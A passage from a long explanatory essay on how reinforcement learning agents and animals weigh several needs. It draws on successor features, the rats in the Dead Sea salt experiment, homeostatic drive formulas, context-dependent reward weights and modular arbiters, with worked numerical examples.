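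The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The experimenters picked the multi-objective agent's best result in each environment after seeing the scores, although they gave the scalar agent as many attempts. In practice, someone would have to know in advance which weights suit slippery ground. The multi-objective agents also learned about body height, which was not part of the scalar reward. The result shows that learning several trade-offs can produce useful behaviour that training on a single reward does not, but a scalar reward can still represent the goal of moving forward.

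### When the features leave something out

All these methods can fail if something the agent never recorded becomes important in a new context. Suppose a heatwave makes shade valuable, and the only shade is on the original ridge, which has 3 units of food and 3 of water. With any non-negative weights that add up to 1, an animal that records only food and water scores the ridge at 3 and the valley at 4 or more, so no choice of weights will send it to the shade.

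If the agent had recorded shade as a third feature, even with a weight of zero, it could respond at once to new weights. With 10 units of shade on the ridge and new weights of 0.3 for food, 0.3 for water and 0.4 for shade, the ridge scores 5.8 and the valley 2.4. The agent would still have no stored policy for seeking shade elsewhere, because shade never affected its choices during training.

A small omission need not be serious. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the features cannot express the new reward exactly. If the nearest weighted sum differs from the true reward by at most 0.1 at each step and γ is 0.9, any policy's value computed from that sum is off by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The heatwave case is worse because the missing feature accounts for most of the reward.

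An agent can also learn its features. In the four-room test, Barreto and colleagues let some agents derive features from their first 20 tasks, and these agents reached good performance sooner than one with features that fitted the reward exactly. But the later tasks rewarded the same three types of object as the first 20. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) addresses the harder problem of choosing features for tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of those features. He identifies the features with the best expected performance across three families of tasks, assuming that the agent stays close to a reference policy. Someone still has to decide which future tasks to allow for, and recording more features to be safe increases the data the agent needs and the number of policies it may have to store.

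## How animals revalue rewards when their needs change

An agent that has recorded where to find shade can go there as soon as a heatwave makes shade valuable. Rats can do something similar with salt. Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, so experimenters can make a rat need sodium for the first time and see whether its behaviour changes.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats to associate a metal lever with a disgusting taste. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away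 from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever.

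The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they licked their lips and paws, as rats do with pleasant tastes, 40 times as often as on any day before the injection. Once their sodium levels had recovered, their attraction to the lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

A stored value for the lever cannot explain this. Suppose a rat's brain keeps one number for each lever and adjusts it after each experience. Fifty squirts of disgusting salt have brought the salt lever's number to −2. If the lever now appears and no salt follows, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the number to −1.8. More such trials would bring it closer to zero but never above it. The rats also changed their behaviour before the first such trial had finished.

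Multiplying the number by the strength of the need does not help either, because −2 times any positive number is still negative. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) instead adds a term, log κ, where κ describes the animal's current state. In the normal state κ is 1 and the term is zero. If sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, the term is about 3 and the lever's value rises from −2 to about 1. But adding 3 to the value of every lever would have made the third lever attractive too. The brain therefore needs some record of which taste each lever predicts, which a single number for each lever does not contain.

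Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), points out that the rats had probably been slightly short of sodium at times before the experiment, and that their ordinary feed was probably slightly salty, so they might have generalised from those experiences. He considers this less likely than an innate response but thinks it worth checking.

### When rats have to taste the food first

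Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices so that the rats could not learn anything new. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, so a rat that took its thirst into account should have favoured the action that used to bring sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to consume a reward in a given state to learn how good it is in that state.

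Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same when thirst decreased. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half on days when they were thirsty and half on days when they were not. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. The experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they liked before testing every rat with the lever disconnected.

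| First tasted the drink when | Tested when | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the others. Rats that had only had the drink while thirsty kept working for it when they didn't need it. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues) reports the same result for hungry rats and food pellets.

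In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave each of 36 rats one drink when it was thirsty and a different drink when it was not. They then taught the rats to earn one drink by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that earned the drink they had tasted without thirst. What they had learned about that drink therefore carried over to an action they learned later.

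This means an animal has less to learn with incentive learning than if it learned every preference separately. Suppose there are 10 foods, 3 levels of hunger and 100 actions that each obtain one food. To learn the value of every action at every level of hunger, the animal must learn 300 values. If it instead learns how good each food is at each level, and which food each action obtains, it must learn 30 + 100 = 130 things. But it still has to try each food at each level of hunger, and it will misjudge any combination it has missed.

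### Why the salt lever was different

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the contrast by the type of learning. The rats in the salt experiment learned that one event predicts another, whatever they do (Pavlovian learning), while the rats that worked for food learned what their own actions bring about (instrumental learning). Computational theories distinguish model-free methods, which store values from past experience, from model-based ones, which predict what will happen and then evaluate it. Dayan and Berridge argue that Pavlovian learning can be model-based, though theorists had generally assumed it was model-free. In their account, the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt, and the brain evaluates that taste using the body's present state. They suggest that the instrumental system values a food by remembering how pleasant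 it was. If so, a rat that remembers strong salt only as disgusting has no basis for predicting that it will be pleasant.

The distance between an action and the food also affects whether the action changes with hunger. In Balleine's early experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but rarely opened the flap. Both are instrumental actions, so the type of learning alone cannot explain the difference.

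*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports a test of this using illness instead of a change in need. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half were given an injection immediately afterwards that made them ill, and the others were given it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. An earlier experiment in which rats filled up on their ordinary food gave the same pattern.

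This may also explain a conflicting result. Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after a single pairing with illness, even if they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues note that his apparatus had no flap, so fewer steps separated the lever from the food.

Byrnes bases a fuller explanation on this distance. In his model, the brain learns a general prediction of how good a plan is, and this prediction can reach far ahead. The brain also learns many predictions of specific bodily events, such as salt arriving in the mouth. These fade if the event is more than a few seconds or a few steps away. The specific predictions go to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also monitor the body's needs. In the Dead Sea experiment, the salt arrived at the moment the lever withdrew, so the lever produced a strong prediction of salt. The prediction was the same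 before and after the injection, but the innate circuits responded to it differently.

A rat that presses a lever for sugar water still has to walk to the dispenser and open it. According to Byrnes, when the rat decides to press, the specific prediction is too weak to affect its decision, which depends on the general prediction. The general prediction comes from experience, so it takes thirst into account only if the rat has already had sugar water when thirsty. Byrnes illustrates this with a story Dickinson tells about himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, and later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he saw it on the stalls.

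Past experience can also make the extra tasting unnecessary. Another laboratory failed to reproduce the original sugar-water result when it used a more dilute solution. Dickinson and Balleine then confirmed that thirsty rats adjusted at once to dilute sugar water. They suggested that it tasted enough like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, for that experience to carry over.

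A general increase in activity can easily be mistaken for a sensible choice. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats both salty and plain water in a chamber. For some rats, pressing a lever brought the salty water, and for others it brought the plain water, while the other drink came without a press. When the experimenters made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had received more salt in training. The need made them more active without directing them to the action that had produced salt. Byrnes suggests that the chamber had become a signal for salt.

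Byrnes presents his model as a hypothesis and accepts that the difference between salt and sugar might contribute as well as the delay. Repeating the Dead Sea experiment with a distraction and a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt could separate the two explanations. If the rats still rushed to the lever on its first appearance, the delay would be a poor explanation.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

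A reward can depend on needs without the animal learning a separate value for each need state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's condition as a list of quantities, H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has a set point, h*, which is its ideal level. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

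D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the body's condition by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With m and n both equal to 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 8 units short of food and 2 short of water therefore has a drive of √(8² + 2²) = 8.25. Option X from earlier (3 units of food, 1 of water) leaves it 5 units short of food and 1 short of water. Its drive falls to 5.10, so the reward is 3.15. Option Y (1 unit of food, 3 of water) leaves it 7 units short of food with 1 unit too much water. Its drive falls only to 7.07, so the reward is 1.18.

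| Shortfall (food, water) | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 3.15 | 1.18 | X |
| 2, 8 | 1.18 | 3.15 | Y |
| 6, 4 | 2.97 | 2.11 | X |

The reward is a single number, but the animal's choice changes with its needs because the formula computes the reward from those needs. If the state includes the needs, this is an ordinary Markov reward. The formula also covers the intermediate state in the third row, which had no entry in the lookup table. It still contains an exchange rate, since one missing unit of food counts as much as one missing unit of water. The units and set points have to come from evolution or a designer.

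The formula also changes which option counts as better. Option Z, with 2 units of food and 5 of water, dominates Y. But if an animal is 8 units short of food and has all the water it needs, the reward is 0.19 for Z and 0.38 for Y, because the excess water lowers the reward more than the extra food raises it. Pareto dominance on amounts is a reliable guide only when more of everything is better or the animal can leave what it does not want.

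Keramati and Gutkin show that drive fits several features of animal behaviour if *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. A unit of food is then worth 8² − 7² = 15 to an animal that is 8 units short, and 2² − 1² = 3 to one that is 2 units short. A strong need also reduces the value of rewards that meet other needs. If the animal that is 2 units short of food is also 8 units short of water, the same unit of food is worth only 0.12.

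Rewarding reductions in drive keeps the agent healthy only if it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. They therefore total 4 whether drive goes from 4 to 10 to 0 or from 4 to 1 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards total −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3 on the first, dangerous route and 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 on the second, safer one. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the route to the set point with the most reward also has the smallest discounted total of drive.

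Such an agent can learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learns the same response because warming up early reduces the later deviation from normal temperature.

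Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much a meal will reduce their drive, since they cannot wait for digestion to find out. The estimate may be innate or learned. This fits an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach. It also means that the reward can be too high for a food like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no energy.

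A learner can have a reward formula that covers every need state and still behave badly in some of them. The formula makes salt punishing at the sodium set point and rewarding below it, but a model-free learner that had encountered salt only at the set point would still have a negative value stored for the lever when its sodium fell. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version, which predicts an action's outcome and then calculates how much it would reduce drive. This version would reproduce the rats' sudden attraction to the salt lever. But unless something limited its predictions, it would also press the sugar-water lever more as soon as it became thirsty, which Dickinson's rats did not do. The theory therefore explains where the reward comes from better than it explains which parts of the brain can use it.

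### Does the brain use a common currency?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines several needs into one number, but that does not show that brains do. The physiologist Michel Cabanac used the word "alliesthesia" for the way pleasure changes with need. For example, food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth is more pleasant when we are cold (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). Cabanac later proposed that pleasure is a common currency in which an animal can compare food, warmth and anything else it might pursue. Neuroscientists including Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argue that the brain represents value on one common scale and chooses by comparing those values.

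The philosopher David Spurrett offers an evolutionary argument for something similar in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018). Actions affect an animal in many ways, such as using or supplying energy and water, taking time, and exposing it to predators. An animal that represents the expected value of its options can allocate its effort more efficiently. He accepts that no organism does this completely or consistently, because producing and using such representations takes resources.

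Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may usually choose without computing values. By value they mean a number on a single scale that measures how much an item is worth in itself, so that it can be compared with anything else. Someone who is very thirsty will take an orange over a car, and someone who needs to travel will take the car, without working out what either is worth. Simple rules can also handle harder choices, for instance by comparing options on one dimension at a time.

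They also point out that different ways of measuring a person's values give inconsistent answers, which would be surprising if the brain used a single scale. Brain activity that rises with value is weak evidence for such a scale, because attention, planned movements and vigour also rise with value. They propose instead that the brain learns directly which actions to take, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do. These algorithms strengthen or weaken the tendency to perform each action without estimating its value.

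This is an argument about mechanism. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of an expert billiards player, who plays as if calculating the geometry without doing so. Similarly, a scalar reward might correctly describe an animal's choices even if nothing in its brain corresponds to the number.

The salt experiment does not settle the dispute. A learned tendency to avoid the salt lever would have persisted after the injection, so direct learning of actions cannot explain the result without some addition, such as an innate response to the prediction of salt. But that response could make a rat approach the lever even if the rat did not value salt and sugar on the same scale. The experimenters measured how the rats reacted to each lever, not how much sugar a rat would give up for salt.

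In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav proposes that feelings drive action directly, with no separate estimate of value. Each possible future a person has in mind evokes feelings that vary on more than one dimension, and the person may have several feelings at once, such as hunger and worry about a deadline. People act to move towards futures that feel better. This account keeps motives separate for longer than converting them into a common currency would, but a person who must choose between eating and finishing the work still needs a way to decide which feeling prevails.

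### What dopamine signals reveal

Much of the evidence for scalar reward in the brain comes from neurons that release dopamine. In the standard account, their activity encodes a reward prediction error, the difference between how good an outcome was and how good the animal expected it to be. If so, these neurons should all carry roughly the same signal.

Dopamine responses to a reward depend on the animal's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt lowered dopamine neuron activity below its resting level in rats with enough sodium. After the rats ran short of sodium, salt produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's formula to such responses. In its simulations, an agent that keeps drinking salt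 water past its set point gets a negative prediction error. A scalar reward computed from needs fits these findings well.

Other evidence shows that dopamine neurons do not all respond alike. Hamidi and Deacon cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that individual neurons encode errors about different features of a situation. They also cite Weber and colleagues (2025), who describe several independent pathways that carry signals from inside the body to the dopamine system. Hamidi and Deacon take this as a challenge to scalar reward.

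But different neurons can signal different errors even when the reward is a single number. Suppose a rat expects 3 units of reward because of where it is and 2 because of a tone, and then receives 6. If the brain credits half of the reward to each feature, the neurons for location signal an error of 0 and those for the tone signal an error of 1. Together these equal the usual total error, the 6 units received minus the 5 expected. Separate pathways from the body don't show that the reward is a vector either, since they may converge later. Stronger evidence for a vector reward would be neurons that track errors about food and water separately, together with behaviour that changes when a new need alters how the brain combines them.

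### What artificial agents can borrow

The salt experiment supports keeping a record of what each outcome contains, as successor features do. The agent also needs a rule for how good each thing is in each state, and the homeostatic formula is one possibility. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the formula to artificial agents. (Another approach builds an agent from several competing learners, one for each need, which the next section covers.)

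The rats had never been short of sodium before, but wild animals often are, so their rule probably came from evolution. Byrnes points out that a severe deficiency can kill, so an animal could die before it learned by trial and error that salt is the remedy. The experiment therefore shows that the rats could generalise to a need they had never experienced, with help from a circuit that natural selection had already fitted to that need. It gives no reason to expect an agent without such help to respond correctly to a new need.

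A designer can supply the rule for some needs. Engineers know the safe ranges for a robot's battery and motors, so they can write the set points into its reward. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover rewards that are not tied to a regulated quantity, such as companionship or novelty. A user's priorities have no obvious set point either, so an assistant would have to learn them from the user.

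An artificial agent need not share the rats' difficulty with distant outcomes. If it can predict that pressing a lever will eventually bring water, and can apply the reward formula to that prediction, it can revalue the lever as soon as its need for water changes. Its learned values may still be unreliable in extreme conditions. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point, and none strayed further than 61 units over 1,500 steps. Staying within that range helps an agent survive, but it also means the agent has never learned what to do if an accident puts it at 100 units.

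Designers should also expect the agent to misjudge its needs, as animals can when food is very tasty. Keramati and Gutkin model such food by adding a fixed bonus, T, to the fall in drive. If drive is the square of the shortfall and each portion supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T at 4 and K at 2, the agent behaves as though its set point were 1 unit higher, so it keeps eating after it has had enough.

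## Letting the context set the priorities

A homeostatic formula turns a shortage of food or water into a priority, but a kitchen robot near a hot stove and an assistant with a new user have no such formula. An agent trained on many reward weights can act on whatever weights it receives, but something still has to choose them in each situation. Designers have tried learning the choice from people's answers, learning it from a reward, and letting parts of the agent compete. Each method should be judged on whether it sets sensible priorities in situations missing from the training data.

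### What a hot stove changes

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a robot arm that may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The heat changes how much the distance to the stove matters for safety, but not how much the robot's owner cares about safety compared with speed. The method learns the effect of context separately from the owner's preferences.

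The robot starts with a list of features scaled from 0 to 1, such as its distance from the stove. For each feature, a small neural network takes the feature's value and the whole state and outputs an adjusted value, called the calibrated feature. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, and the weights represent the owner's preferences.

For example, suppose the calibrated stove feature is 1 − heat × (1 − distance), with a weight of 0.6, and speed has a weight of 0.4. A short route passes close to the stove (distance 0.2, speed 1), and a long route stays far from it (distance 1, speed 0.5).

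| Stove heat | Score of short route | Score of long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Short |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | Long |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | Long |

An owner in a hurry, with weights of 0.2 for the stove and 0.8 for speed, would prefer the short route even at full heat, because it scores 0.84 against 0.60 for the alternative. The same calibrated feature works for both owners, so a robot that has learned it from one needs to learn only the weights from the other. The feature can also matter by degrees, whereas in Dietrich and List's reason-based account a property either matters or doesn't.

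To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot respects that feature better, or whether they are equal. If the stove is off in both, the right answer is "equal" at any distance, so the network learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. The robot then learns the weights by asking which of two states the person prefers overall.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people on three tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The comparison method trained a shared network on up to 50 simulated preferences and had to learn the effects of context on its own. Each method first received 100 answers when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three, and then had to learn ten new preferences. The method with calibrated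 features needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, and after only five or ten questions it was up to 15% more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

The test suited the method. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes. When context affected only one feature, the experimenters also specified which one, so the method could use all 100 questions on that feature.

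The results are good evidence of generalisation to new preferences, but weaker evidence of generalisation to new contexts, because the test states came from the same range as the training states. Even within that range, the learned features wrongly varied with distance when the stove was off, and with the cup's position when the cup was empty, because randomly chosen pairs of states seldom covered those cases.

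Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the utensil's distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each. Without knowing which was which, they rated the original feature and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every trained version above the original. Ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. People can therefore teach such a feature in a reasonable time, though they judged it on a screen rather than by watching a robot use it.

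They also disagreed about what effect the context should have. Six of the 12 wanted roughly the same relationship between sharpness and distance, and the other six wanted five different ones. A rule learned from one group may therefore not fit someone new. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) proposes mapping each context to a distribution of preferences instead of a single set, so that a cautious planner can avoid options that some people would strongly dislike.

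The method also requires that context change only how much features matter. If a pan is about to burn, a hot stove also makes speed more important to the owner, so the weights themselves have to change.

### A network that sets the weights

The weights can also be learned from a reward. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, train one network to set the weights for another. They take the idea from a theory that emotions regulate which of a person's goals comes first, but they do not claim that their network has feelings.

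The weight-conditioned inner agent is trained with the envelope algorithm and then frozen. At each step, the outer network observes the state and outputs weights, and the inner agent takes the action that scores highest under them. The outer network's only reward is 1 for every step the agent survives.

The main test uses a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses one. Fruit earns an achievement reward, and a battery restores the agent's energy. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help. The table gives averages over 200,000 games.

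| Source of the weights | Steps survived | Fruit collected |
|---|---|---|
| Outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first until the batteries run out, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 each) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first when energy is at 3 or below | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| None: an agent trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The outer network learned something close to the battery rule. In 1,000 further games, its weights were nearest to pure achievement in 2,760 states, and no battery was left to collect in 93.3% of those. The battery rule alone provides about four-fifths of the network's gain over the best fixed weights. The network also uses intermediate weights, which may account for the rest.

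The outer network puts fruit first once the agent can no longer recharge, even though it is rewarded only for survival. This is probably because the inner agent survives a little longer when the weight is on achievement, since it keeps looking for fruit. When most of the weight is on energy, it tends to ask for help once it has collected the batteries, which ends the game. The outer network need not have learned that fruit is worth having, and the agent trained directly to survive collected almost no fruit.

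This design therefore still has a scalar as its top-level objective. The weights show what the agent is pursuing at each moment, but a single number, survival, determines what the outer network learns to prioritise. To make the weights follow a user's wishes, a designer would have to replace survival with a measure of the user's satisfaction that reflects the trade-offs the user cares about.

The outer network can choose only among behaviors the inner agent has already learned. Liu and colleagues prove that this restriction causes no loss if, in every state, some set of weights makes the inner agent act as the best possible policy would. When that condition fails, they bound the loss using the distance between the best policy's action probabilities and the nearest available ones. But if all the policies are deterministic, that distance is either 0 or 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a distance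 of 2 allows a loss 18 times the value of the best policy, so the bound is of little use unless the match is perfect.

In a larger test with a third objective, safety, the agent survived for 14.8 steps, compared with 16.3 for an agent trained directly to survive. The network again shifted its priorities as the situation changed. But both tests used the kind of grid the network had trained on. Testing it on a box with ten batteries, or on a much larger grid, would show whether it had learned how energy relates to survival or only what worked on small grids. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to continuous movement or to environments the agent can only partly observe.

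A simpler design stores a few sets of priorities, or profiles, and mixes them. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), an agent can ask for hints in a task that is sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. Its preference for hints is about 6 when it is sure the task is volatile, about 1 when it is sure the task is stable, and about 3.5 when it considers the two equally likely. Mixing handles uncertainty between two familiar contexts, but the result always lies between those two extremes, so a third context that needed a preference of 10 would require a new profile.

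### Tracking priorities that drift

An agent may also receive unreliable weights from outside. In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) study an agent whose true weights are hidden. It receives a noisy version of them and a delayed report of its budget, the highest cost it may incur at each step. A network estimates the current weights and budget from the last few steps. The agent then mixes these estimates with the values it received, relying less on the estimates when they are uncertain. If the received weight for food is 0.8, the estimate is 0.4, and the estimate makes up a quarter of the mix, the agent uses a weight of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

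In the tests of changing priorities, the true weights moved a quarter of the way towards a random new set every 50 steps. BECON earned more weighted reward than three rival methods on all eight tasks. It scored 4.45 against 3.37 for the next best method on a simulated humanoid, but only 7.08 against 7.03 on a building's heating and cooling. BECON never exceeded its budget, but the rivals also stayed within it throughout in 21 of their 24 results, so the test is weak evidence of how well BECON handles tight budgets.

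A longer history averages out more noise but includes more out-of-date weights. On a four-objective task with a simulated ant, the score was 7.3 with no history, 8.6 with four steps and 7.9 with 16. Relying too much on the estimate can also lower the score sharply. On a five-objective running task, the score fell from 6.9 when the estimate's influence was capped at a quarter to 1.7 when it could completely override the reported weights.

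BECON has no rule for setting weights from context. Its true weights change at random, so nothing in the agent's surroundings explains why speed matters more now than it did a minute ago. Because the recorded rewards are separate for each objective and do not depend on the weights, and the environment stays the same, the only evidence about the true weights is the series of noisy reports, which BECON in effect smooths. This is useful when a user's instructions are vague or late, but an agent could not learn from it how to set its priorities in a heatwave.

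The agent in *Learning What Matters Now* (2025) adapts by relearning quickly instead. Whenever its priorities changed, its performance fell and then recovered, while rival methods barely recovered. An agent that had learned how context determines priorities could have responded correctly from the first step after each change.

### Modules that compete

A designer can give each motive its own learner instead of setting weights centrally. In Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), each learner estimates how much of its own reward every action will bring. An arbiter adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

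The modules have to learn from what the agent does, just as a vector learner must use the same next action for every objective. With Q-learning, a food module and a water module would each value a fork at 10 units, even though the agent can get only one or the other there. The arbiter would add these values to get 20 and choose the fork over a path with 6 units of each. With the Sarsa method, each module learns from the action the arbiter chooses. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole, while Q-learning in separate modules does not.

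The arbiter always adds in the same way, so any sensitivity to context has to come from the modules. The homeostatic formula can provide it. Suppose each module's reward is the decrease in its squared shortfall, and the agent chooses between the familiar options X (3 units of food, 1 of water) and Y (1 of food, 3 of water). If the agent is short of 8 units of food and 2 of water, the food module's reward for X is 8² − 5² = 39 and the water module's is 2² − 1² = 3, for a total of 42.

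| Shortfall (food, water) | X | Y | X, with water in half-litres | Y, with water in half-litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 42 | 18 | 51 | 27 |
| 2, 8 | 18 | 42 | 63 | 159 |
| 6, 4 | 34 | 26 | 55 | 71 |

As before, the formula covers the intermediate state in the third row. But if someone else wrote the water module and measured water in half-litres instead of litres, all the module's values would quadruple and the choice in the third row would switch from X to Y, as the last two columns show.

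Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, compared modular agents of this kind with agents that used a single network for all their needs. In the modular design, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, each sub-agent learns about one need, and the sub-agents compete when the agent chooses an action. The modular agents kept their needs in balance better, explored without added randomness, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew.

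One plausible reason for the exploration is that when the thirst module determines the action, the food module learns about places its own choices would not have led to. This is an advantage in learning, but it doesn't show that a scalar reward could not represent the same goals, since the single-network agents were rewarded with one combined measure of the same needs.

### Why there is no ideal arbiter

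The half-litre problem is general. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. If different programmers wrote the modules for these two goals, adding up the modules' values can give poor results because the rewards may not be on the same scale.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that no arbiter can avoid this problem and still have every property a designer might want. Arrow's theorem concerns voters, and here the modules take their place. The arbiter has to produce a complete and transitive ranking of the actions, and an ideal one would meet five conditions:

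- It works for any values the modules might assign.
- If every module prefers one action to another, so does the arbiter.
- Its ranking of two actions depends only on how the modules value those two.
- Rescaling one module's values does not affect the ranking.
- No single module always gets its way.

If there are at least three actions, no arbiter meets all five. Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose the food module ranks three places in the order field, hedge, stream. The water module ranks them stream, field, hedge, and the safety module ranks them hedge, stream, field. Two modules rank the field above the hedge, two rank the hedge above the stream, and two rank the stream above the field. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give an overall ranking.

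A designer therefore has to give up at least one condition. Letting one module always win gives it strict priority and leaves the other motives almost no influence. Restricting the modules' values is risky, because a new context may produce values that the designer ruled out. If the agent doesn't have to follow preferences that all the modules share, it could choose an action that every module considers worse than another. If the ranking of two actions may depend on a third, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can reverse its preference between the original two, as it did under Weber's rule of comparing shares of the best available amount.

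The rescaling condition is the one to drop, because it prevents the arbiter from using the information it needs, which is how much a unit of food counts against a unit of water. The modules of a single agent serve the same body or owner, so evolution or a designer can set an exchange rate between them. The comparison is harder to justify if the modules represent different people, such as the farmers and lakeside residents who disagree about a reservoir, because nobody can directly check whether one person's loss is larger than another's.

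Dropping the condition makes a solution possible but does not determine how to weigh one module's reward against another's. Bhat and colleagues propose that the programmer write these trade-offs down explicitly, treating arbitration as scheduling the modules. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* instead makes the arbiter a learner with its own reward, so the scales of the modules' rewards no longer matter. The arbiter's reward is a top-level scalar, like the survival reward in the emotional-preference design.

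### Motives without reward

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman questioned whether motives need rewards. In 2009 he proposed "architecture-based motivation", in which some reflexes produce goals the way a blink reflex produces a movement, without any calculation of benefits. Something an animal perceives triggers a new goal, and the animal may pursue it without expecting any reward. Evolution could preserve such a mechanism because it helped the animal's ancestors, for instance by making them play and so learn, even though the animal does not represent that benefit.

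If anyone may add a reward to each goal after seeing what an animal pursues, the claim that rewards explain its behaviour rules nothing out. A defender of reward could reply that achieving the goal is itself the reward, but that reply has this problem. Splitting outcomes to fit a person's choices had the same fault.

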